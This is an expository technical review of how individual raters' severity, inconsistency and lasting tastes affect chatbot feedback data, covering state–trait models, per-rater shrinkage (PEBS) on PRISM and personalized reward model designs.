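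Psychologists separate lasting differences between people from passing ones with latent state–trait theory. As *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory* sets it out, an observed score is a person's state plus error, and the state is a lasting trait plus a deviation specific to the occasion. For answers whose quality is known, a user's ratings then follow

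rating − quality = lasting part + occasion part + error

The lasting part of Ben's ratings is his user offset. The occasion part is the same for everything he rates on one day but changes from day to day, for example after a bad night's sleep. The error differs from one rating to the next.

Ben's ratings from the same day share his lasting part and that day's occasion part, while his ratings from different days share only the lasting part. An analyst can therefore estimate the size of the occasion part from how much more alike same-day ratings are than ratings from different days. This requires data from at least two days. *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* describes these models as needing repeated measurements over time for the same reason.

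Suppose that the lasting part varies between users with a standard deviation of 10 points, the occasion part also has a standard deviation of 10, and the error has one of 20. The variances are 100, 100 and 400. Now average n ratings by one user, spread evenly over m days. The lasting part is the same in every rating, so its variance stays at 100. Averaging m independent occasion parts reduces their variance to 100/m, and averaging n errors reduces theirs to 400/n. The reliability of the average, as a measure of the lasting part, is the lasting part's share of the total:

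reliability = 100 / (100 + 100/m + 400/n)

| Number of ratings | One rating a day | All ratings on one day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | .50 | .36 |
| 20 | .80 | .45 |
| 100 | .95 | .49 |

Ratings from a single day cannot raise reliability above .50 here, however many there are, because they all share the same occasion effect. Twenty ratings spread over four days give a reliability of .69.

An analyst also can't detect the problem from one day of data. If the analyst randomly splits each user's 100 ratings into two halves and averages each half, the two averages correlate at .96 across users. Ben's two averages are similar because the same bad night affected both. PRISM's roughly 21 opening ratings per person come from about an hour of work, so they resemble the right-hand column of the table much more than the middle one.

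### Response styles over years

Survey researchers study similar habits, which they call response styles. The extreme and midpoint styles correspond to extremity and centrality. A person with an acquiescent style tends to agree with any statement.

Wetzel, Ludtke and colleagues (2016), in *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years*, followed extreme and acquiescent response styles in a German panel study. Lasting traits explained on average between 49% and 59% of the variance in people's styles on a given occasion. This variance excludes measurement error, so the rest was specific to the occasion and about equally large, as in the example above.

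If people answer the same questions twice, stable opinions can look like a stable response style. To avoid this, Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert (2010), in *The Stability of Individual Response Styles*, gave the same people two online questionnaires, a year apart, with no questions in common. They still found an important stable component in the four response styles they measured, and demographics explained only a small part of it.

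In a separate article, Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert (2010) found that extreme and acquiescent response styles are largely but not completely consistent within one questionnaire. Their preferred model includes an autoregressive effect, so a person's style at one point depends partly on their style just before. If chat ratings behave similarly, the errors in ratings from one sitting are not independent, and a hundred such ratings contain even less information than the table suggests.

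These studies are good evidence that the way a person uses a rating scale can stay the same for years. They are weaker evidence that severity is as stable, because the participants were answering survey questions about themselves, not judging the quality of someone's work.

### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a retest of preferences between chatbot answers. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

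| First choice | Same answer preferred three days later | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Ignoring ties, a user who picks their usual favorite with probability p each time will pick the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% when p is .80. Even a perfect model of these users' tastes could predict only about 80% of their individual choices. The same calculation puts this limit at about 85% for strong preferences and 71% for slight ones.

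The 15-percentage-point gap between strong and slight preferences is plausible but uncertain. Its 95% margin of error would be about 22 points even if all 75 judgments were independent, and they came from only ten people. The researchers also chose pairs of answers that differed substantially because of the memories, so agreement may be lower on more similar answers.

Some ratings may not reflect a settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same prompt and answer more than once. In 136 of the 683 pairs they found (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. They also report an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the 20%. Even if the ratings in every other pair differed by almost 15 points, those in the 136 pairs would have to differ by about 59 points on average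 to produce that figure.

They then classified the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, meaning ratings with no preference behind them, and 14 to be preferences people had constructed on the spot. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the 57% share of non-attitudes can't be used to estimate how much feedback in general lacks a preference.

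Some of these cases may have other explanations. The person who rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have left the slider untouched the second time, which PRISM records as a 50. PRISM also shows answers side by side, so a greeting may get a lower rating when it appears beside a better answer. Inattention may also explain some cases, although Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who passed attention checks.

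In the state–trait model, a non-attitude appears as pure error, while a constructed preference may also depend on the occasion. More ratings help only if the user has a lasting preference to estimate. If Ben has no view about greetings, averaging a hundred of his ratings will only show where he tends to put the slider.

### Do passing states outweigh traits?

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) claims that 72–74% of the psychological variation in what people write is within the same person and 26–28% is between people. If that held for chat feedback, a user's lasting traits would poorly predict their feedback in any one conversation.

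The claim rests on Reddit posts, not on ratings or conversations with chatbots. The researchers took three posts from each of 1,667 people, all from different forums. They extracted features from each post in two ways, one using word lists and the other a language model. GPT-4o, rather than the people themselves, then used these features to answer personality and motivation questionnaires as if it had written the post.

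The 72–74% also includes measurement error, because the analysis estimates the occasion part and the error together. That error is probably large, because when both methods scored the same posts on the same trait, such as extraversion, the scores correlated at only .06 on average.

Harry and colleagues argue against this reading partly because a post's whole profile of 26 scores correlates at .71 between the methods. But two profiles can look similar even when neither method can distinguish between authors, because the questionnaires use different answer scales and almost everyone scores higher on some traits than on others. The researchers also point out that the within-person share is nearly the same for all 26 traits, but errors from one shared procedure could produce that too. The study gives little reason to think that states outweigh traits in chat feedback.

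### What individual PRISM users reward

Chen and colleagues addressed the question more directly by estimating which features of an answer each PRISM participant rewarded. They compared only answers to the same prompt, so a user's severity cancels out, and measured 12 features of the text, including length, lists and refusals. Length had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on average, with the other features held constant.

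To find out how much people differ, they split the weight on each feature into three parts:

weight in one conversation = average weight + person part + conversation part

This is a state–trait model in which each conversation is a measurement occasion. Each person's ratings were also divided by the usual spread of that person's ratings within a conversation. Otherwise, someone who uses the whole slider would seem to have stronger tastes than someone who stays near the middle.

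On this adjusted scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, and the person part had a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights are normally distributed, about two-thirds of people have a weight between 0.06 and 0.40, and about 9% reward shorter answers. Refusal language had the next largest person part, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Person parts were statistically significant for five of the 12 features after correction for multiple tests. For most features, though, the conversation part was at least as large as the person part.

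If the statistical model is right, there is fairly strong evidence that users differ lastingly in how much weight they give to length. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much including these differences improves the model's fit, was 103. It never came near that value in 100 datasets simulated without such differences. The estimate also stayed at 0.17 after Chen and colleagues accounted for users' habitual prompt length, since people who write longer prompts tend to prefer long answers more strongly. However, a method with fewer assumptions gave an interval wide enough to include no lasting differences.

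"Lasting" also means less here than in the survey research, because the PRISM data show only that tastes carried over between conversations, not that they would last for months. Someone who was in a hurry during the study may have favored short answers in all six conversations, and the model's estimate of their lasting tastes would include that preference.

#### Too few conversations to learn one person's taste

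Chen and colleagues next split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights separately in each. The two sets of estimates correlated at only .021 on average, which is still consistent with the finding that people differ. When the researchers simulated people with real differences of the estimated size, the halves correlated at .044 for length, because three conversations provide little information about one person.

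The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to predict how reliability grows with more data, gives a rough idea of how much would be enough. If one half has a reliability of r, then k times as much data has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = .044, reaching a reliability of .50 takes 22 times as much data, or a little over 60 conversations. Reaching .80 takes about 250 conversations. These estimates assume that the user's taste doesn't change in the meantime and that the user rates up to four answers per prompt, as in PRISM, whereas a typical chatbot user sees one answer and rarely rates it.

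Participants' stated reasons were much steadier. Their ratings of how much each quality had mattered to a choice correlated at .55–.76 between halves. The correlations fell to .29–.54 when the researchers compared only how each person ranked the qualities relative to one another. Some of the steadiness seems to come from a general tendency to rate every reason high or low, as a rater trait would produce.

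#### What personal information adds to prediction

For people with at least four conversations, Chen and colleagues tried to predict which answer a person would rate higher in a conversation the model had not seen. A linear model with the same weights for everyone got 65.8% of pairs right. The table shows how several changes affected this pair accuracy:

| Change to the model | Change in pair accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
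|---|---|---|
| The person's written feedback from other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| The person's taste for particular chat models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Feature weights estimated for each person | −0.02 | not significant |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| A better model for everyone, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

The best personal information corrected about 13 pairs in 10,000, while the better pooled model corrected about 111. That model used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and can capture more complicated patterns than a linear model. Even the gain from written feedback is doubtful, because the intervals don't account for the 12 comparisons the researchers made.

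The personal weights slightly improved predictions of the ratings themselves, but not of which answer a person preferred. Chen and colleagues had already pulled each person's weights toward the average (shrinkage), so the gains weren't small simply because noisy estimates were used without adjustment. They also found no clear increase in accuracy for people with more earlier conversations, but hardly anyone had more than six in total.

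Asking users directly may work better than inferring their tastes from ratings. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight, and people who had asked for longer answers gave it more. But the researchers' software detected requests for shorter answers from only 7% of participants and for longer answers from 24%. Stated preferences may also last, since 92% of the 530 PRISM participants who returned two years later stood by theirs.

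### Do Arena users disagree about the best models?

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, seem to find far larger differences between users. They ranked 20 chat models separately for each of the 115 Chatbot Arena users with at least 25 votes, then compared these rankings with the overall one. With Bradley–Terry scores, the average correlation was .04, which would mean that a typical user can learn almost nothing from the overall ranking.

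The average correlation for the same votes was .43 when calculated with Elo ratings, a system from chess that adjusts a model's rating after every vote. If users' tastes were unrelated to the overall ranking, this correlation should also have been near zero.

The difference likely arises from how the two methods treat models with few votes. Suppose a user saw one model twice and preferred it both times, and saw another ten times and preferred it nine times. The standard Bradley–Terry fit gives the first model an infinitely high score, because a higher score always makes two wins out of two more probable. Under the paper's Elo settings, all models start at 1,000 points, and against average opponents the first model gains about 31 points and the second about 100. Elo in effect shrinks the scores of models the user has rarely seen toward the starting score. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest instead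 that Bradley–Terry captures individual preferences that Elo averages away, but random noise would produce the same pattern.

Users had an average of 59 queries. At one vote per query, each of the 20 models would appear in about six votes. Suppose everyone had identical tastes, and the models' true win rates varied around 50% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Six votes estimate a win rate with a standard error of about 20 points. The correlation between one user's results and the true ranking would then be roughly

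√(15² / (15² + 20²)) = .60

For a user with only 25 votes, the highest expected correlation would be about .43. A small number of votes alone could therefore explain much of the gap between the Elo result and a perfect correlation. If the highest expected correlation is .60, the observed .43 implies that users' true rankings correlate with the overall one at about .7. That figure depends on the assumed spread of win rates, but it suggests moderate disagreement. Some of that disagreement would come from users asking about different topics, on which different models do best.

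The paper's confidence intervals show how precisely the average correlation is known, not how noisy each person's ranking is, so they don't settle whether users have distinct personal rankings. A better check would split each user's votes in half and compare the rankings from the two halves. If a user's two rankings agree with each other no better than they agree with the overall ranking, there is no sign of a personal ranking.

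Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted users' Elo ratings from the topics and style of their questions, with 35% less error than predicting the average for everyone. The improvement is probably overstated, because they tested the model on only 18 users and had chosen the model's design by its performance on those same users.

### When severity drifts

So far, the lasting part has been a constant, but a user may also become gradually harsher or milder. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, gives each rater a separate severity for each period and ties it to the one before:

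severity today = severity yesterday + random change

The model estimates how much each rater's severity typically changes. Uto tried it on 134 essays that ten raters scored over four days. Most raters were steady. One had severities of −0.71, −0.71, −0.68 and −0.72, while the least steady had −0.58, −0.94, −0.56 and −0.36. Five more raters were told to behave in particular ways, and the model correctly estimated rising severity for the one told to become harsher each day.

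This worked because all the raters scored the same essays, each in a random order. If one rater's scores fell on Thursday, the other raters' scores for those essays could show whether the essays were worse. The model also needs a starting assumption about how much raters usually drift, which matters more when data are scarce. In Uto's simulations, assuming very little drift made the estimated changes too small, while allowing for large drift made steady raters look unsteady. With only a few thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings per user each year, the assumption would largely determine the estimated drift.

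Mignemi and colleagues study two other changes over a sequence of ratings. Their dynamic model lets discrimination rise or fall as raters warm up or tire. It also lets a rater's severity toward one object depend on the quality of the object rated just before:

expected extra severity = pull × quality of the previous object

With a pull of 0.2, an excellent answer of quality 2 makes the rater 0.4 logits harsher toward the next one. On the three-point scale used earlier, an answer of quality 1 would then receive an average rating of 1.25 instead of 1.40. This is a short-lived contrast effect rather than a drift in the rater's severity.

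Better chatbots could have the same effect over months. If every reply has quality Q and the pull is 0.2, quality minus severity is Q − 0.2 × Q = 0.8 × Q, so the ratings miss a fifth of any improvement. A user who judged replies only against their expectations would give the same average rating however good the chatbot became.

Suppose Ana's ratings average 75 in both January and June, although the replies have improved by 10 points. A model that accounts for the improvement will estimate that she has become 10 points more severe. That may be right if replies that impressed her in January now seem ordinary. Or she may be giving the chatbot harder tasks now that it can handle them, in which case the new replies are no better for her purposes and her standards haven't changed.

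A developer could check by asking her in June to re-rate some of the replies she rated in January, leaving out any that are out of date. These replies would link her earlier and later ratings, just as shared answers link different users' ratings. If she rates them 10 points lower on average, her standards have probably risen. As with shared answers, a precise estimate would take about 32 replies. The developer should also spread them over several days, because one bad day in June could otherwise look like a lasting change.

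Higher standards make Ana less satisfied without changing which of two replies she prefers. If the developer adds 10 points to her June ratings to correct for severity, the old replies will seem to satisfy her as much as before, even though she now expects better ones.

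## What does correcting each user's rating scale gain?

If rating habits last, correcting for them should make a user's future ratings easier to predict. Raj tested this on PRISM with PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), the slope-and-offset method introduced earlier.

### How PEBS works

Raj trained one reward model for all users on 26,876 pairs of PRISM answers. The model picked the preferred answer in 64% of pairs from users outside its training data. Raj then fitted a straight line predicting each user's ratings from the reward scores, which gave that user's slope and offset. Before fitting the line, PEBS subtracts the user's average reward score from each score, so the offset equals the user's average rating.

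A line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable. The last step is therefore shrinkage, which pulls each user's slope and offset toward the population average:

shrunk estimate = population average + weight × (user's estimate − population average)

weight = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values between users, and V is the squared standard error of this user's estimate. Suppose offsets have a variance of 100 between users, and one user's ratings scatter with a variance of 500. V is then 500 divided by the number of ratings. If Ben's average rating is 16 points below the population average, PEBS gives him these offsets relative to that average:

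| Ben's ratings | V | Weight | Offset after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.50 | −8.0 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.80 | −12.8 |
| 45 | 11 | 0.90 | −14.4 |
| 95 | 5 | 0.95 | −15.2 |

The example is close to Raj's estimates for PRISM, which are 116 for the variance of offsets and 552 for the scatter of ratings. Slopes take more ratings to learn than offsets. For a slope, V also depends on how much the reward scores vary, because it is hard to learn how ratings respond to scores when the scores are similar. Under the PRISM estimates, the offset reaches a weight of 0.5 after about 5 ratings, and the slope reaches it after about 21 if the user's scores have a variance of 1.

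PEBS has to estimate τ² from the same users, but this reduces accuracy only slightly. In Raj's simulations with 1,394 users, the squared error was only 0.2% higher than with τ² known exactly.

### How much better the predictions get

Raj fitted each user's line to four-fifths of the user's ratings, predicted the other fifth, and rotated the fifths. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical miss that counts large misses more heavily, for 1,394 PRISM users:

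| Method | Error in rating points | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Separate fit for each user | 23.73 | 7.0% |
| Separate fit with shrinkage | 23.33 | 8.58% |

Correcting each user's rating scale gives a consistent but modest improvement of about two points on a 100-point scale. Raj found similar gains with three different reward models. Most of the remaining error is scatter within each user's ratings that the reward score does not explain, and more precise offsets and slopes would not remove it.

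Raj also ran a stricter test, in which PEBS learned from each user's earlier ratings and predicted the latest fifth. The gain was 7.55%. The correction therefore carries over to later ratings, but in PRISM those usually come within the same hour or so. The test doesn't show whether an offset would still work months later.

The gain fell further, to 5.88%, when Raj held out whole conversations. The gain from correcting offsets alone fell from 7.46% to 4.70%, so over a third of that gain depended on other ratings from the same conversation. Those ratings share a topic and a mood, and many share a chat model because participants continued each conversation with the model they had rated highest. This part of the gain seems to come from the conversation rather than from the user's lasting habits.

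A similar problem affects the whole study if a user's mood lasts the full hour. In the earlier example, the variance is 100 for users' lasting parts, 100 for their occasion parts, and 400 for errors. If everyone rates on a single day, PEBS can't separate the first two, and it estimates a variance of 200 between users. A user with 20 ratings then gets a weight of 200 / (200 + 400/20) = 0.91, which shrinks Ben's −16 to −14.5. The best estimate of his lasting offset is only −7.3, because half of the variance between users on that day is temporary.

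### How many ratings a user needs

PEBS did worse than the common scale when users had about three ratings and better from five ratings onward. Separate fits without shrinkage needed 20 ratings to match the common scale. Raj therefore recommends using the common scale until a user has given five ratings, then switching to PEBS.

The loss at three ratings is a little surprising because a correctly weighted estimate should have less error than the common scale. In the example with variances of 100 and 500, the common scale leaves an average squared error of 100 in a user's offset. With three ratings, V is 167, and correct weighting would reduce the error to 100 × 167 / (100 + 167) = 62. Raj attributes the loss to a trade-off between bias and variance, but correct weights would already balance the two. The weights were therefore probably wrong for such small samples, perhaps because ratings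 from the same user are less independent than the formula assumes.

Five ratings per user are easy to collect in a paid study. Kirk and colleagues report that PRISM contains 68,371 ratings, or about 49 per participant. But in the study by Nam and colleagues, Google's developers used thumbs so rarely that an average user would need about a year and a half to leave five. A thumb also carries less information than a position on a slider, so five thumbs would probably not be enough.

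### Most of the gain comes from users' averages

Raj tested the two parts of the correction separately. Correcting only offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and correcting only slopes reduced it by 0.74%. Correcting both reduced the error by about one percentage point more than correcting offsets alone.

The offset gain also appeared when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they no longer matched the answers. A line fitted to shuffled scores is nearly flat, so it predicts roughly the user's average rating for every answer. Most of the improvement therefore comes from knowing that average, which a developer could calculate without a reward model.

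The result is hard to attribute to correcting for severity, because a user's average rating also depends on topics, answer quality and taste. Any of these would make past averages useful for predicting future ratings.

Slopes do require meaningful reward scores, but they are no easier to interpret. Suppose that reward scores have a standard deviation of 1 and that two users both have a slope of 3:

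- Carla likes exactly what the reward model scores highly, but she keeps to the middle of the scale, so each reward point adds only 3 points to her ratings.
- Farid uses the scale normally, and each point of his own liking adds 10 points to his ratings. But his liking correlates at only .3 with the reward score, which gives a slope of 10 × .3 = 3.

Carla's slope is low because of how she uses the rating scale, whereas Farid's is low because his taste differs. In this example, Carla's ratings fall on the line, while Farid's scatter around it with a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. PEBS uses the same value for the scatter of every user's ratings, so it treats the two slopes alike. Farid needs a reward model that captures his preferences, which correcting his slope can't provide.

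Raj attributes most of the variation in PRISM slopes to differences in what people value, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.6 (95% interval 13.8 to 17.5). The ratio is good evidence that slopes really differ between users, but weaker evidence about why, because a lasting rating habit like Carla's would also count as signal. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM users differ in how much they reward length. This supports a role for taste, because a user who dislikes long answers will respond weakly to a reward model that favors them. Slopes probably reflect both taste and how people use the scale, so a system that treats them purely as rating habits will sometimes remove a preference.

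### Why the choice of answer doesn't change

PEBS makes ratings easier to predict, but it doesn't help a system choose between two answers, because neither an offset nor a positive slope changes their order. Pair accuracy on PRISM was 0.6834 both with and without the personal corrections. (The 64% reported above is for users the reward model had not seen.)

The correction is useful when the level of a rating matters. For example, a service might pass Ben's question to a more expensive model if a 55 from him means that he is dissatisfied. If the service only needs to show him the better of two drafts, the uncorrected reward model does just as well.

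Correcting one user's scores would not help most reinforcement learning on them much either. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the chat model writes several answers to the same prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes how GRPO then standardizes the rewards within that group by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Multiplying the original rewards by a slope of 10 and adding an offset of 35 gives 45, 55 and 65, which standardize to the same values, so the training signal does not change.

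The slope can still affect methods that don't standardize rewards. These methods usually combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model, and a larger slope gives the reward more weight relative to that penalty. If Ben's slope were larger than Ana's, his model would change more than hers, although both would move in the same direction if they shared a reward model.

#### Retraining on relabeled pairs

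Raj reports much larger gains from using corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and then training a new chat model on those pairs with DPO. Raj tested the new models on pairs from the 20% of users left out of the training data. Pair accuracy rose by 8.81 percentage points for Llama-3-8B in a single training run. For Mistral-7B, it rose by an average of 12.90 points over seven runs, with a 95% interval from 11.97 to 13.82.

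With seven runs, the Mistral result is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But correcting rating habits probably didn't cause the gain. If both answers in a pair belong to the same user, the correction can't change which one scores higher, so corrected and uncorrected rewards should produce the same labels. The test users were also new, so the trained model had no personal slope or offset for them.

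A more likely explanation is that relabeling replaced people's inconsistent choices with a reward model's steadier judgments. Raj could check this by relabeling the same pairs with uncorrected rewards. If accuracy rises just as much, the personal correction contributed nothing. Also, pair accuracy measures agreement with labels on existing answers, not whether people like the answers the retrained models write.

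### Results on other data

PEBS also reduced the error by 9.66% on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 items on a scale from 0 to 100. There are 15,000 ratings, so each person rated every item, and differences between people's averages can't come from differences in the items they rated. This makes the offsets much easier to interpret than PRISM's, but, as in DICES, they still combine the rater's severity with sincere differences of opinion about what is harmful.

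On PluriHarms, correcting only offsets or only slopes made predictions worse, but correcting both made them better. On PRISM, the gains from the two separate corrections nearly add up to the gain from correcting both, as they should when the scores are centered for each user. Raj concludes that both corrections are necessary, but the difference between the datasets needs an explanation before a developer relies on that conclusion.

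The size of the gain can also depend heavily on the setup. On a set of OpenAssistant conversations, PEBS reduced the error by 1.21% under one procedure and by 8.33% under another, which replaced the reward score with a different input and selected people differently.

The method failed on MultiPref, in which annotators compare answers on a five-point scale. Raj's formula, which uses a small pilot to forecast the gain, came within 0.2 percentage points of the actual gain on four datasets of ratings. For MultiPref it forecast 18.0%, but the actual gain was 0.5%. Raj attributes the error to the assumption that users' slopes and offsets follow normal distributions, which doesn't suit such data. The small gain is less surprising, because severity has little effect on comparisons.

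The largest failures came from a test without individual raters. HelpSteer2 provides ratings of five qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, but no annotator IDs, so Raj treated each quality as a rater. With reward models trained only on coherence, PEBS reduced the error for coherence by 42% when the underlying language model was Phi-3-medium, but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B.

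The scores from those two models varied unusually little, with standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.32. This may explain the failures, since a slope estimated from nearly constant scores can take almost any value. Raj considers the link only a correlation. A developer could at least check that reward scores vary enough before fitting slopes.

### Is the common reward model fair to every user?

In principle, a shared reward model could distinguish a user who rates harshly from one who gets worse replies. Suppose the model gives the replies Ben received an average score of 1 and those Ana received an average score of 2, and each reward point is worth 10 rating points. Ben's ratings average 55 and Ana's average 65. Subtracting 10 × 1 from Ben's average and 10 × 2 from Ana's leaves 45 for both, so they are equally severe, and Ben's ratings are lower because he got worse replies.

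PEBS gives up this advantage by centering each user's scores. It assigns Ben an offset of 55 and Ana one of 65, so he looks 10 points harsher. The offsets also include any real difference in the average quality of the replies they rated, so that difference gets counted as harshness. This doesn't hurt predictions as long as Ben keeps getting worse replies, so a low prediction error doesn't rule out the mistake.

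If a developer left the scores uncentered, the reward model's errors would distort the offsets, as in the earlier example of replies about tax law.

Demir and colleagues measured one such error by changing only the person described in a prompt. They scored the same answers, swapping words such as "she" and "he" where necessary, under prompts about white or Black people and under prompts about men or women. A Skywork reward model scored the answers about 0.24 higher on average under the white and male versions. If one reward point corresponded to 10 rating points, the users behind those prompts would look 2.4 points harsher than they are. This error is small compared with the differences between individuals, whose offsets in PRISM have a standard deviation of about 11 points, but it would not average out within a group.

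Dialect can have a less regular effect. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compares reward scores for matched texts in standard American English and African American English, and finds an average difference in all but two of the reward models tested. One exception is a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, apparently one of the three that Raj used. But every model scored standard American English higher on some tasks and African American English higher on others, so a speaker's apparent severity would depend on the mix of tasks, and no single offset could correct it.

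A reward model can also be less accurate for some users without being biased on average. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used a set of rules to translate prompts and answers into African American English. On the translated text, 17 reward models predicted preferences less accurately, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Such errors affect slopes even when scores are centered. If a fifth of the variation in a user's reward scores is random error, a true slope of 10 is estimated as about 8, so the reward model's error makes the user seem to compress the rating scale.

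Trying several reward models is only a partial check, because the models can share errors. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found significant differences between demographic groups in the average scores of eight leading reward models. Nemotron's pattern of scores across groups correlated at over .8 with the patterns of five of the other seven models. Raj's gains with three reward models therefore don't rule out a shared bias.

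#### The worst-served tenth of users

One result seems to show directly that reward models fail some PRISM users. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a personalized reward model that averaged 64.8% accuracy on users in its training set. For the tenth of users with the lowest accuracy, it averaged 37.9%, well below chance.

Much or all of this gap could be noise. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reports a median of only 15 test pairs per user in PRISM's published split. If the model were 64.8% accurate for every user, and each user had 15 independent test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth of users would still average about 43%. With 10 pairs each, they would average about 38%. Pairs built from the same few ratings are not independent, which adds noise. To show that a reward model serves certain users badly, researchers would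 need to check whether the same users have low accuracy on a second set of pairs.

Even perfect pair accuracy would not guarantee that scores are comparable between users, because pair accuracy tests only the order of answers to the same prompt. A more direct check is to have users rate a shared set of answers, then compare each user's severity estimated from those ratings with the offset PEBS estimates from that user's own chats. If the two disagree for users of a particular dialect or on a particular topic, the PEBS offsets in those cases are measuring something other than severity.

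### Who is predicted worse

PEBS made predictions worse for 392 of the 1,394 users, or 28.1%. A similar share would get worse predictions even if all the method's assumptions were true, so this figure isn't by itself evidence that the method suits some people badly. In the example with variances of 100 and 500, the PEBS offset would be less accurate than the common scale's for 25% of users with 20 ratings and 35% of users with 5 ratings.

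The users who lose are mostly those with ordinary rating habits. The common scale is already right for a user whose true offset equals the population average, so a personal estimate can only add error. The next table shows the expected error for an average user and for one who is 20 points harsher, leaving slopes aside:

| True offset | Ratings | Common scale | Separate fit | With shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
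| 0 | 5 | 22.4 | 24.5 | 22.9 |
| 0 | 20 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 22.7 |
| −20 | 5 | 30.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| −20 | 20 | 30.0 | 22.9 | 23.1 |

The average user loses at most half a point from shrinkage, while the harsh user gains at least five. The rare users whose habits really are extreme gain the most compared with the common scale. Raj describes shrinkage as a poor fit for these users, and it does serve them less well than a separate fit would, but the difference here is small.

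Even with this correction, a system will misjudge harsh users at first. If Ben's true offset is −20 and he has given five ratings, PEBS will on average estimate it as −10. The system will then treat the other 10 points as dissatisfaction and may change answers that he liked. For a lenient user, the system will make the opposite error and treat some of the user's habitual generosity as satisfaction with the answers.

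People who rarely leave ratings will stay in this position longest. Raj warns that they may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups and recommends auditing the results for minority raters. Shrinking each user toward the average of their demographic group instead would probably not help much, because background characteristics explain little of the variation in PRISM offsets.

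## Do personalized reward models learn preferences or rating habits?

Personalized reward models are meant to learn individual tastes like Farid's, which PEBS can't capture. The main designs train on choices between two answers, which keeps a rater's severity from affecting what the models learn. Inconsistency still affects it, and so does any lasting reaction to the text of an answer.

### A vector placed before the prompt

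The personalized model in PRISM-X uses P-RLHF. Kirk and colleagues build each user embedding as a weighted mix of ten shared components, so only ten numbers are specific to each user. Training uses the DPO loss and gives equal weight to the user's own embedding and the generic one.

A user's severity cancels here, as it does in ordinary DPO, but it would not cancel if a developer used KTO to train the embeddings on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

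Inconsistent choices affect a user's embedding even when the data are pairs. Suppose two users like long answers equally, but one picks the longer answer 88% of the time and the other, who clicks carelessly, picks it 62% of the time. To fit these choices, the longer answer's reward must exceed the shorter one's by 2 for the first user and 0.5 for the second. In DPO, the reward is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised an answer's probability. With β at 0.5, as in PRISM-X, an exact fit multiplies the odds of writing the longer answer rather than the shorter one by e^4, or about 55, for the first user but by only 2.7 for the second. The careless user therefore gets a less personalized model, even though both users have the same preference.

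### Weights on shared reward functions

Another design assumes that people care about the same qualities but weigh them differently:

user's reward = weight 1 × score 1 + weight 2 × score 2 + …

A neural network learns the scoring functions from many users' choices, so the system needs to learn only a few weights for a new user. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) calls the shared scores reward features. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method, PReF, which estimates the weights from 10 to 20 choices. PReF selects each new pair of responses to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible.

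PReF's weights don't separate how much a user cares from how consistently they choose. David and Ella made identical choices because one cared more and the other chose more consistently, so PReF would give them identical weights. Doubling every weight and halving every score also leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, and Shenfeld and colleagues address this by adding a penalty on large weights. The penalty stabilizes training but can't separate David from Ella. It also pulls weights toward zero rather than toward the population average, so a new user with few choices looks almost indifferent.

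*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) uses weights that are never negative and add up to 1. This fixes their overall size, so inconsistency can look like mixed taste. Suppose one scoring function puts the longer answer 2 points ahead and another puts the shorter answer 2 points ahead. The user who picks the longer answer 88% of the time gets weights of 1 and 0. For the careless user, who picks it 62% of the time, a plain model of this kind needs weights of 0.625 and 0.375, as if this user substantially liked short answers. The paper's method, VRF, also estimates how uncertain each user's weights are, but varied choices raise that uncertainty whether they come from varied tastes or from carelessness.

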